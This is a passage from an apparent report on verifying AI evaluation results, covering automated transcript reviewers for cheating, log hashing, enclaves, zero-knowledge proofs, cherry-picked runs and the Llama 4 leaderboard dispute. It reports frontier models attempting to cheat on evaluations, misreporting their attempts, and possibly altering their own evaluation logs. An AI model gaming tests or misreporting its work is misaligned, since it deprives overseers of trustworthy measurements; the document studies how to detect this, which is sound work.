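CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a fuller system, in which three reviewer models get the transcript, the original grade, the intended solution and a set of instructions. The instructions list the benchmark's known shortcuts, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and add a category for anything else. For each suspected shortcut, a reviewer returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

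For example, three reviewers might give scores of 8, 6 and 3 to a transcript in which a model searches the web before it submits a flag. The average is 5.7, so the transcript goes to a person, who opens the numbered messages. If the model found a manual for a programming language, the transcript was a false alarm, but if it found a walkthrough of the same puzzle, the pass shouldn't count.

Much of CAISI's work went into reducing false alarms. It started with reviewers that flagged too much and refined their instructions after people had checked the results. The reviewers struggled to tell whether an attempt had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the grade. They also mistook unusual but legitimate solutions for shortcuts, especially in security puzzles, and became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. An outsider would need those solutions too, but benchmark makers have reason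 to keep them off the web. CAISI suggests sharing them on request.

Dubois and colleagues add that reviewers sometimes claim to see things that aren't in the transcript. Making them cite the passage helps. Some reviewers also started doing the task themselves instead of grading it, until the researchers clarified the instructions.

### False alarms and misses

Kapoor and colleagues measured how often such flags were correct. They used GPT-5 to review transcripts in Docent, a tool that applies written criteria to them, and checked some of the flagged transcripts by hand.

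| Benchmark | What the reviewer looked for | Flags that were right | Flags checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broken instructions | 87% | 49 |
| TAU-bench | Broken instructions | 94% | 36 |
| CORE-Bench | The agent checking its own work | 100% | 31 |

The results are good, but the samples are small. Even with 31 right out of 31, the true error rate could be as high as 9%. None of the three checks covered the criterion for cheating, which is probably harder to judge. The researchers also didn't measure misses, because confirming a flag is much easier than searching long transcripts for something the reviewer overlooked.

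High precision on common behaviour may not carry over to rare behaviour. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain an invalid pass, and an automated reviewer catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 24 bad transcripts and 199 good ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right. A person could still use the flags to read 223 transcripts instead of 10,000, but reporting the raw number of flags as the rate of cheating would overstate it more than sevenfold.

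Six bad transcripts would remain among the 9,777 that the reviewer passed. A person would need to read more than 3,800 of those, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the six. Testing the reviewer on transcripts known to be bad takes less work. UK AISI tested a monitor for its security evaluations this way, using cases that people had identified by hand, as *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains. AISI still calls the monitor's results lower bounds, and rightly, since the known cases may not include any of the tricks that nobody has noticed yet.

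Tasks that can't be solved honestly would be a harder test of the reviewer. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that some leading models cheated on most of them. Any pass on such a task must be invalid, so the reviewer should flag every one.

The UK monitor flagged attempts at cheating in every model it covered. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating remains in those results.

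Asking the model whether it cheated would take less work than reading its transcript, but AISI found the answers unreliable. Models didn't consistently report attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about the attempt. A reviewer therefore has to look at what the model did, including its commands and their results.

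Some faults are hard to find in transcripts. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), transcripts can reveal an agent reading the answers, or listing every possible answer to satisfy a grader that searches for the right word. But it recommends also using other methods to detect a grader that mishandles the word "not". A loophole that no agent has used yet leaves no trace in any transcript, so somebody has to inspect the grader too.

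### What volume changes

Writing review criteria is a bigger obstacle than cost. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed only 2,184 of the 21,730 attempts with Docent, and each benchmark needed its own criteria, which people had to write and refine. At GPT-5's price in September 2025, a single pass over all 2.5 billion Princeton tokens would have cost about $3,100 for the input, while the evaluations themselves cost about $40,000.

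The length of transcripts causes more trouble than their number. Language models tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts, so Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting transcripts into parts. But some shortcuts show up only when the parts are read together. A model might read a file containing the answer early on and submit that answer two hundred steps later, and neither step would look suspicious alone.

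Software can help people navigate long transcripts while leaving the judgement to them. *Transect* (2026) presents a program that turns a transcript into a report of what the agent did, with each entry linked to the original step. The program can use language models to label the activities, and a reader who doubts a label can check the linked step.

An outsider also has to choose which model reviews the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, so a developer's own model is a poor choice as the only reviewer of that developer's transcripts. Using models from several companies reduces this risk. It also produces disagreements between reviewers, which CAISI found useful for spotting unclear rules.

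## Testing whether the log is genuine

When a developer tests its own model on its own servers, nobody else has a copy of the log. A dishonest developer could replace failed attempts with invented successes. It could also run a stronger model and log the results under a weaker model's name, in which case every transcript would come from a real run. Recomputing the score and reading the transcripts might not reveal either kind of fraud.

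Equity Funding's files also looked genuine, and the hard evidence against them came from a bank and some policyholders. An evaluation has no policyholders to check with, so the nearest substitute is the model itself, because an outsider with access to it can rerun the same test.

### Running the test again

Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For each of eight developers, it took the best-scoring model it had tested and compared the published score with its own. The models came out between 2023 and 2025.

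| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
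| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used another evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed. Of the other seven published scores, six are higher than Epoch's, and the average gap is 1.1 points. This could be luck, since seven coin tosses give six or more heads one time in 16. Developers also know what prompts and settings suit their models, and using them can add a point or so without any dishonesty.

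The comparison covers one test and one model per developer, so it can't show how developers report results for weaker models or on other tests. A rerun also repeats some faults in the original. For example, if GPQA's answers had been in a model's training data, both scores would be too high.

Equity Funding's conspirators could answer the auditors' letter to the bank because the company had supplied the address. Reruns can have a similar weakness. Anyone can download the DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and run them on any computer they choose. The other four models run only on computers that the developers or their partners control, so an outsider's questions go to the company whose score is in doubt. That company could recognise a public test question and pass it to a stronger model. Epoch's results give no reason to suspect this, but a rerun through the company's service can't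 rule it out.

### How much honest scores differ

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a score of 80% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. Much of this uncertainty comes from the chance that another set of similar questions would have been easier or harder.

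A rerun uses the same questions, so that part of the uncertainty disappears. Suppose the model always answers 140 of the questions correctly, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. It still scores 80% on average, but only those 40 questions can change the result. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of success on question *i*, the standard deviation of a rerun's score is

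√(Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)) / *n*

In the example this is √(40 × 0.25) / 200, or 1.6 points. The gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.6 × √2, or 2.2 points. A five-point gap falls within the usual 95% margin, but two genuine runs would differ by at least that much only about one time in 40.

Epoch used its full standard errors, so a gap had to be about 4 points for Grok 4, and more than 6 for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, to count as significant. The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations, but any of the eight developers could have added three points to an accurate score without the gap counting as significant.

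An outsider who also has the developer's log can do better by comparing the two sets of results question by question. Suppose the model fails the same 20 questions in each of ten reruns, but the log records passes on 15 of them. One such pass could be luck, because a model with a 5% chance of passing a question will fail it ten times in a row about 60% of the time, but 15 would be almost impossible to explain by luck. The outsider would still have to rule out innocent causes, such as a different prompt or a higher limit on the model's reasoning.

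### Why an exact repeat is difficult

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Evaluators can make the software always pick the most likely token instead, but the output may still change. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the same model, prompt and software produce different outputs on different graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models.

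Rerunning a model can produce different text because of rounding. If a calculator keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but they also round, and the order in which they add numbers depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are handling at once. The resulting differences rarely matter unless two tokens are almost equally likely, when they can change which one the model chooses. As Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*, one changed choice alters all the text that follows.

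Someone with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the full prompt and the random seed could reproduce a run much more closely. Some methods also compare fingerprints of the model's internal values, allowing for rounding. But Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed models never have the weights, the hidden instructions or the seed.

The model behind a name can also change. Song lists ways a provider can save money without telling customers, including rounding the weights more coarsely, cutting the reasoning budget and sending some requests to a smaller model at busy times. If the provider does this to only a few requests, customers can't detect it from the text alone. Developers also withdraw old models, and outsiders can then no longer rerun evaluations on them.

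Outsiders can't rerun many other evaluations because the questions are private or the run costs too much. The Princeton team's agent evaluations cost about $40,000 to run once.

### Fixing a record in time

An easier precaution is to make sure that nobody can change the log later without leaving evidence. This relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of the character "0" begins 5feceb66, and the hash of "1" begins 6b86b273. In practice, nobody can construct another file with the same hash as a given file.

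The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer computes the log's hash as soon as the run ends.
2. It sends the hash to a public register that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. The register records the time.
3. Other organisations keep copies of the register, so that its operator can't quietly rewrite it either.
4. Anyone who later receives the log computes its hash again and compares it with the one in the register.

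If the log's hash differs from the one the developer published, this is not the log that the developer registered. The hash reveals almost nothing about the contents, so a developer can publish it on the day of the run even if the questions are secret. The developer should add random characters to short entries before hashing them, because otherwise anyone could identify a "0" or "1" by hashing both and comparing the results.

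A developer can also commit to every attempt separately with a hash tree. It hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash remains. For 1,500 attempts this takes 11 rounds. The developer publishes only the last hash. It can later prove that a particular transcript was in the original set by showing that transcript and 11 hashes from the tree, while the other transcripts stay private. The computing time is negligible. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to all the intermediate values of one calculation by a seven-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds.

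*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes checking random samples of records that a developer has already committed to. Committing first matters because staff at Equity Funding forged a policy's file after an auditor had asked for it. If they had needed to register a hash of every file in advance, they would have had to forge tens of thousands of files before knowing which ones anybody would open. In 1972 they also rebuilt the insurer's records for the whole year, which monthly hashes would have exposed.

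A hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was taken. Equity Funding's staff had been entering invented loans since the 1960s, and a hash taken the same evening as an entry would still have matched the false ledger. An AI developer could likewise invent transcripts before registering their hash. This would be easier than the forgery at Equity Funding, where clerks never finished writing the files, because a language model could probably produce 1,500 plausible transcripts in a day. Registering a hash is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and rules out later tampering, but an outsider also needs evidence that the run took place.

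### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can supply part of that evidence. They include a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed-off area of memory that the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read or change it. When software starts inside the enclave, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key from the manufacturer. The signed statement is called an attestation.

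*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks for the person relying on an attestation. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer. The hash must match that of the approved software. The statement must also contain a random number that the checker has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old attestation.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a secure enclave to run evaluations for two parties who do not trust each other. The auditor wants to keep the test questions from the developer, who wants to keep the model weights from the auditor. Each checks the enclave's attestation and then sends its encrypted material. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model and the test. It then publishes the statement in an append-only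 register.

The researchers tried the design on a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, using exam questions, text summaries and prompts that might draw out toxic replies. They ran 500 prompts per test on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Nitro had no GPU support, so they used ordinary processors and rounded the weights to four bits to save memory.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Exam score |
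|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, less rounding | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper puts the overhead at 21.7 times the running time on a GPU, but this figure matches the ordinary processor without the enclave. With the enclave, the model takes about 48 times as long as on a GPU, so a 1,000-token answer would take about nine minutes. The exam score fell mainly because of the coarser rounding, and the enclave made little difference. A developer could therefore get a genuine signature on a score that understates its full model's performance.

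Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times, but noted that such enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, which large models need. Nvidia has since removed that limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that encrypt the links between GPUs and attest to the whole arrangement. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attestation took an average of 1.16 seconds for a processor and GPU together. Tinfoil (2026), a company with a commercial interest in such enclaves, promotes them as a "verifiable clean room" for AI audits.

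Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia's guarantees for its H100 chip exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". This exclusion matters more here than in most uses of enclaves, because a developer testing its own model may have the machines in its own building. Running the test in a data centre that the developer can't enter would be safer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on chips from several manufacturers, so that a reader can choose which to trust, but then a break-in on any one of those chips could leak the weights and the questions.

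An attestation also covers only what happens inside the enclave. If an agent searches the web during a test, the signature can't show that the pages it received were real. Somebody has to read the approved test code, because the chip would also sign the output of a program that always prints 95%. In this design only the total score leaves the enclave, so nobody outside could check whether the model cheated. The test code could avoid this by also producing an encrypted log and including its hash in the signed statement. The developer could still repeat an attested run and publish only the best result.

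### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It lets a developer prove, without revealing anything else, that a model with particular weights produced a particular text from a particular prompt. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash of them, and then attaches a proof to each answer.

It may seem surprising that anyone can check such a calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and a method by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how to check a product cheaply. Suppose the developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where

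*A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)

*B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)

*C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51)

The last number in *C* should be 50. The checker picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 2), and multiplies *B* by it to get (17, 23). Multiplying *A* by the result gives (63, 143), but multiplying *C* by (1, 2) gives (63, 145), so the claim is false. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and this check takes about 50 million. If the random numbers come from a large enough range, a false product almost never passes.

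Proof systems for language models apply related checks to every step. They usually derive the random numbers from a hash of what the prover has already committed to, so the prover can't adjust its figures to suit them. Zero-knowledge systems also add random masking to hide the weights.

These systems have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* tested zkLLM, a system from 2024. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve in November 2026, and Solberg published Sable the same month.

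| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5 |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 32 billion |
| Time to prove | 388 seconds for one run of the model | About 110 tokens per second | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of proof | 0.18 MB | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | About 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
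| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is 72 times the normal computing work per GPU, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable. These figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic used a fast commercial-style set-up as its baseline, while Solberg used Sable's own software.

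The financial overhead can be modest. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that price, proving one answer of this length to each GPQA Diamond question would cost about $13. Proving the 2.5 billion tokens in the Princeton logs would cost about $39,000, roughly as much as the evaluations themselves. The second estimate is optimistic because the largest models would cost more and many agent transcripts are longer than the 16,384 tokens Sable has handled.

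A bigger difficulty is that the proofs cover a slightly different model. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, so their results depend on the order in which numbers are added. FlashProve and Sable instead use whole-number arithmetic, which always gives the same result. On a standard text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version agreed with its ordinary counterpart at 93.2% and 90.6% of positions on two sets of text. Test scores changed much less. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two benchmarks. To get a proof that matches a published score exactly, the developer would have to run the evaluation on the whole-number version from the start.

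The systems also differ in how much they prove. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the most likely next token given the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard. Sable checks the whole answer, including the random choices, but proofs for about 20,000 answers would leak a closed model's weights.

Song's FlashProve-Next, a separate project despite the name, is meant to avoid the substitute model. It lets the developer run its normal software and then proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for rounding. Under the default settings, a provider could do almost half of the computation wrongly, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, would affect nearly all the steps and fail the check. That is reasonable for catching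 providers that cut costs, but a developer inflating a score might only need to change a few tokens, such as the final letter of a multiple-choice answer. An evaluation would therefore need a proof that covers the whole answer.

Even a perfect proof covers only the model, so it doesn't show that the grader marked the answer correctly or that an agent's tools returned real results. The proof software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's collaborators proved the security of FlashProve's protocol with the proof checker Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

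### Whether the released model took the test

A genuine log can still come from a model that customers never get. Pogorelec points out that outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves. A fairly simple solution is for the developer to publish one commitment to the weights, which both the evaluation and the later service must match. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, users receive each answer with a signed statement of the model's hash and its audit score.

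*AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, calls this one of the more practical applications, both technically and commercially. Developers also have reason to want it, because it would reveal an employee or intruder who had tampered with the model.

Matching weights do not guarantee the same behaviour. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, but Fable's safety filter affected its score on a coding test. A useful commitment would therefore have to cover filters, hidden instructions and effort settings as well as weights. Song's design covers hidden instructions and the sampling rule, but its first version leaves out separate filtering models.

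### What providers offer in late 2026

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had documented as of 22 May 2026. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves, but neither let customers verify that a hosted model had run inside one. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such service. Nvidia's chips support attestation, but none of the four companies made it available to the people calling its models.

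Microsoft, which Ansari left out, is an exception. Bicakci reports that Microsoft's Azure service can run a language model inside an enclave, under a public policy that specifies the approved model, software and hidden instructions.

Google, Amazon and OpenAI also offered tools for running evaluations, though OpenAI had scheduled its tool to close on 30 November 2026. None of the three companies signed the scores. Anthropic and Google sign a model's reasoning, but only so that their own systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back. Ordinary logs are the main evidence available, but they may not exist. According to noze, Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't record calls to its models unless the customer turns logging on.

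No provider in Ansari's review offered zero-knowledge proofs. Ansari put them in a category that typically needs five to ten more years of research, because they required far too much computation for the largest models. That forecast now looks pessimistic, because FlashProve came out less than two months later and handled a 400-billion-parameter model. But FlashProve is still a prototype, and nobody has used it to certify a published score.

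An evaluator who wants a signed result now can rent an enclave with GPUs and run an open-weight model in it, or a closed model if the developer agrees to supply the weights. The test code and records should be kept where the model can't access them, because a model that can run commands may be able to alter its own evaluation log.

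## Finding runs that were left out

Suppose a developer runs an evaluation ten times, publishes the highest score and hands over the complete log of that run. The score matches the log, the transcripts contain no cheating, and a signed hash shows that the log is genuine. An outsider who checks all this will still overestimate the model, because the developer left out the other nine runs.

Reading more of the log won't reveal a run that was left out of it. In 1975 the AICPA counted unrecorded transactions among the "largely insurmountable" limits of auditing. Its example was a debt that a company keeps off its books. To be sure of finding the debt, an auditor would have to write to practically every possible creditor.

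Equity Funding's staff mainly added false entries, such as loans and policies, and auditors could check each one. When staff left out a real debt in 1969, the lender noticed and complained. An AI developer can mislead people by reporting only real runs and leaving others out, and no outside party is in the lender's position to notice a missing run.

Staff sometimes discard runs for innocent reasons, such as a server failure or a wrong setting. But if they see the scores before deciding which runs were faulty, they will probably look harder for faults in the low-scoring ones.

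### What the best of ten is worth

Repeated runs of one model give slightly different scores. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a run scores less than *x* standard deviations above the model's average. The best of *n* runs falls below that level only if all of them do, which has a probability of

Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*</sup>

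The median score for the best of ten runs is about 1.50 standard deviations above the mean, because a single run falls below that level 93.3% of the time and 0.933<sup>10</sup> is about 0.5. The expected score for the best run is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations, or 2.3 points, above the mean.

| Equally good runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Gain with a 1.5-point spread |
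|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 points |

The first few runs bring most of the gain, so selection doesn't require many runs. Two points can also change a ranking. For example, IQuest Lab's corrected score on SWE-bench Verified was one point behind Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

One published score can't prove that a developer picked the best run, even if an outsider knows the model's true average. A single honest run beats the average by at least 2.3 points about 6% of the time. Scores from many benchmarks would be stronger evidence. Across 20 benchmarks, single honest runs should beat the average on about ten, while the best of ten runs would almost certainly beat it on all 20. But the outsider would have to rerun every benchmark several times to estimate the averages, and would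 also have to rule out innocent explanations such as better prompts.

A developer can fairly publish its best result if it discloses how many runs it chose from. A reader who knows that a score is the best of ten can subtract about two points. A developer can also fairly count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, as long as it discloses that rule. The rule suits work where answers are easy to check, such as code that comes with tests.

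Developers can also choose among settings. Five prompts, four temperatures and three ways of extracting the answer give 60 combinations. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), papers typically report only one set of such choices, and extra runs are cheap enough for searching among them to become "routine and largely invisible".

### Llama 4 on the chatbot leaderboard

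The best-known dispute over selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of contests between the two. The site's operator was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena.

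On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put that version in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then found in Meta's small print that this version, which Meta had optimised for conversation, was not the one it had released.

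Two days after the release, LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena also said it was releasing more than 2,000 of the contests for public review and adding the downloadable Maverick to the site.

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". Meta vice-president Ahmad Al-Dahle denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions.

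The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules. That seems generous, because LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, had a policy of listing only models that outsiders could download or use online, and the experimental version apparently did not qualify. Willison, an independent AI researcher, complained that he couldn't even use the model that had earned the score.

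Yann LeCun later gave a harsher account as he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit", and reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on poor terms. He had also said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

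If he was right, Meta's table could have contained only genuine scores and still been misleading. Suppose one variant scores 80 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 65 and 75. A table with the better score on each test would show 80 and 75, though neither variant achieved both.

### The variants behind the ranking

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 anonymous variants on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 launch. It tested another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories tested none.

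The researchers combined records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To count the anonymous variants, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their identity. This was a completeness check because it started from evidence outside the published ranking. It was possible only because the variants were answering requests from the public, and outsiders could not have collected the same evidence about private runs on a developer's own servers.

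Singh and colleagues then estimated how much a company gains by testing many variants and publishing only the best. In a simulation of variants with an average rating of 1200, trying 20 of them raised the best rating by about 50 points. The paper's summary of the same simulation contradicts this, giving about 100 points for ten variants.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and they used its models for a live test.

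| Models entered | Ratings | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It added that any company could test variants under a policy that had been public since March 2024.

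The margins are about 21 points either way, so they overlap, and two equally good models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company that publishes only its best rating benefits from this kind of luck. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated a little over 20 points too high on average. Arena's figure of 11 points would fit margins of about 10 points, so the disagreement is probably partly about how many votes each variant receives.

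Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the stronger objection that the simulation does not distinguish choosing a lucky score from choosing a better model. If Cohere's two larger models had been equally good, a 38-point gap would have arisen only about 3% of the time. One of them was therefore probably better at pleasing voters, and releasing it would not deceive anyone.

This defence doesn't cover Maverick, because Meta released a different model from the experimental version that got the high rating. Fresh votes wouldn't have corrected that rating if voters really preferred the experimental version. They also don't help with an ordinary benchmark score, which stays the same after publication.

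Arena first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that companies could still submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. The public also loses evidence of how well a company's attempts usually turn out. The number of unpublished results may be large. In 2025, LMArena counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public models.

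### What the leaderboard changed

After the dispute, Arena said it would mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apply to any model that a company tested anonymously before release. The model's score stays preliminary until the site has "enough fresh votes", but the rules don't specify a number.

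A company can also get a preliminary score shortly before a model's public release. It must then confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if they turn out to differ. This rule addresses the problem with Maverick fairly directly. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) already included it. That version also had a sentence letting developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for public models, which the current rules omit.

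Once Arena begins testing a public model, it won't pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. If every evaluation worked this way, nobody could drop a bad run. But companies can still test several unreleased variants, withdraw any of them and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, such as to three at a time, but Arena has done neither.

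### Registering an evaluation before it runs

A developer could send an outside registry a plan before the first run that fixes the model version, tasks, settings, number of runs and scoring rule. If the plan listed three runs, readers would expect three results or an explanation. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations, calls for evaluators to use a time-stamped repository, so that readers don't have to trust them about the plan's date.

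The easiest way to cheat is to run the evaluation first and register the plan afterwards. The registry can prove when the plan arrived, but it can't show whether the developer had already seen the results.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by using models that were not yet available when the protocol was registered. The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models and, on 25 March 2026, registered a protocol that specified which kinds of future models would count. They applied it to six models released later, starting with xAI's Grok 4.20, which provided the main test.

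A developer can't use this method, because it has access to its own model before anyone else does. The benchmark's owner could provide similar protection by releasing new questions only after the developer has registered the plan and a hash of the model.

A developer could also register 20 plans and report the results of only one. Someone therefore has to look for plans without results, which is at least possible if the registry is public.

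Plans also change. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logs 147 amendments to its own work, keeps every negative result and discloses four defective launches that were halted and redone. Making so many amendments weakens the original commitment, but a dated record lets readers judge changes they would otherwise never learn about.

Some researchers use registration in 2026, but it is far from standard. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues did not require it as of October 2025. Reuel and colleagues preregistered their own literature review, but their database of published scores does not include plans made before a run, which they left to separate registration systems.

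*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, comes closer to what developers publish. For full credit on one item, a developer must state whether it registered in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party, how it would interpret the results. Such registration makes it harder to redefine a worrying result as a safe one, but it doesn't limit the number of runs. There seems to be no public example of a leading developer registering all the benchmark runs for a product launch.

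### Numbering every run

Businesses number their invoices so that a missing one leaves a gap. Evaluation software could number its runs in the same way. If a developer publishes run 10 and the counter started at 1, outsiders can ask for the other nine. An ordinary run identifier wouldn't allow this, because it doesn't show how many runs there were.

Staff can easily evade a counter on the developer's own computer by resetting it, installing a second copy of the software or running the test without it. An outside registry should therefore issue a number for each run before it begins and keep a list of them. The developer would have to report a result for each number, even if it was only "crashed after 40 tasks".

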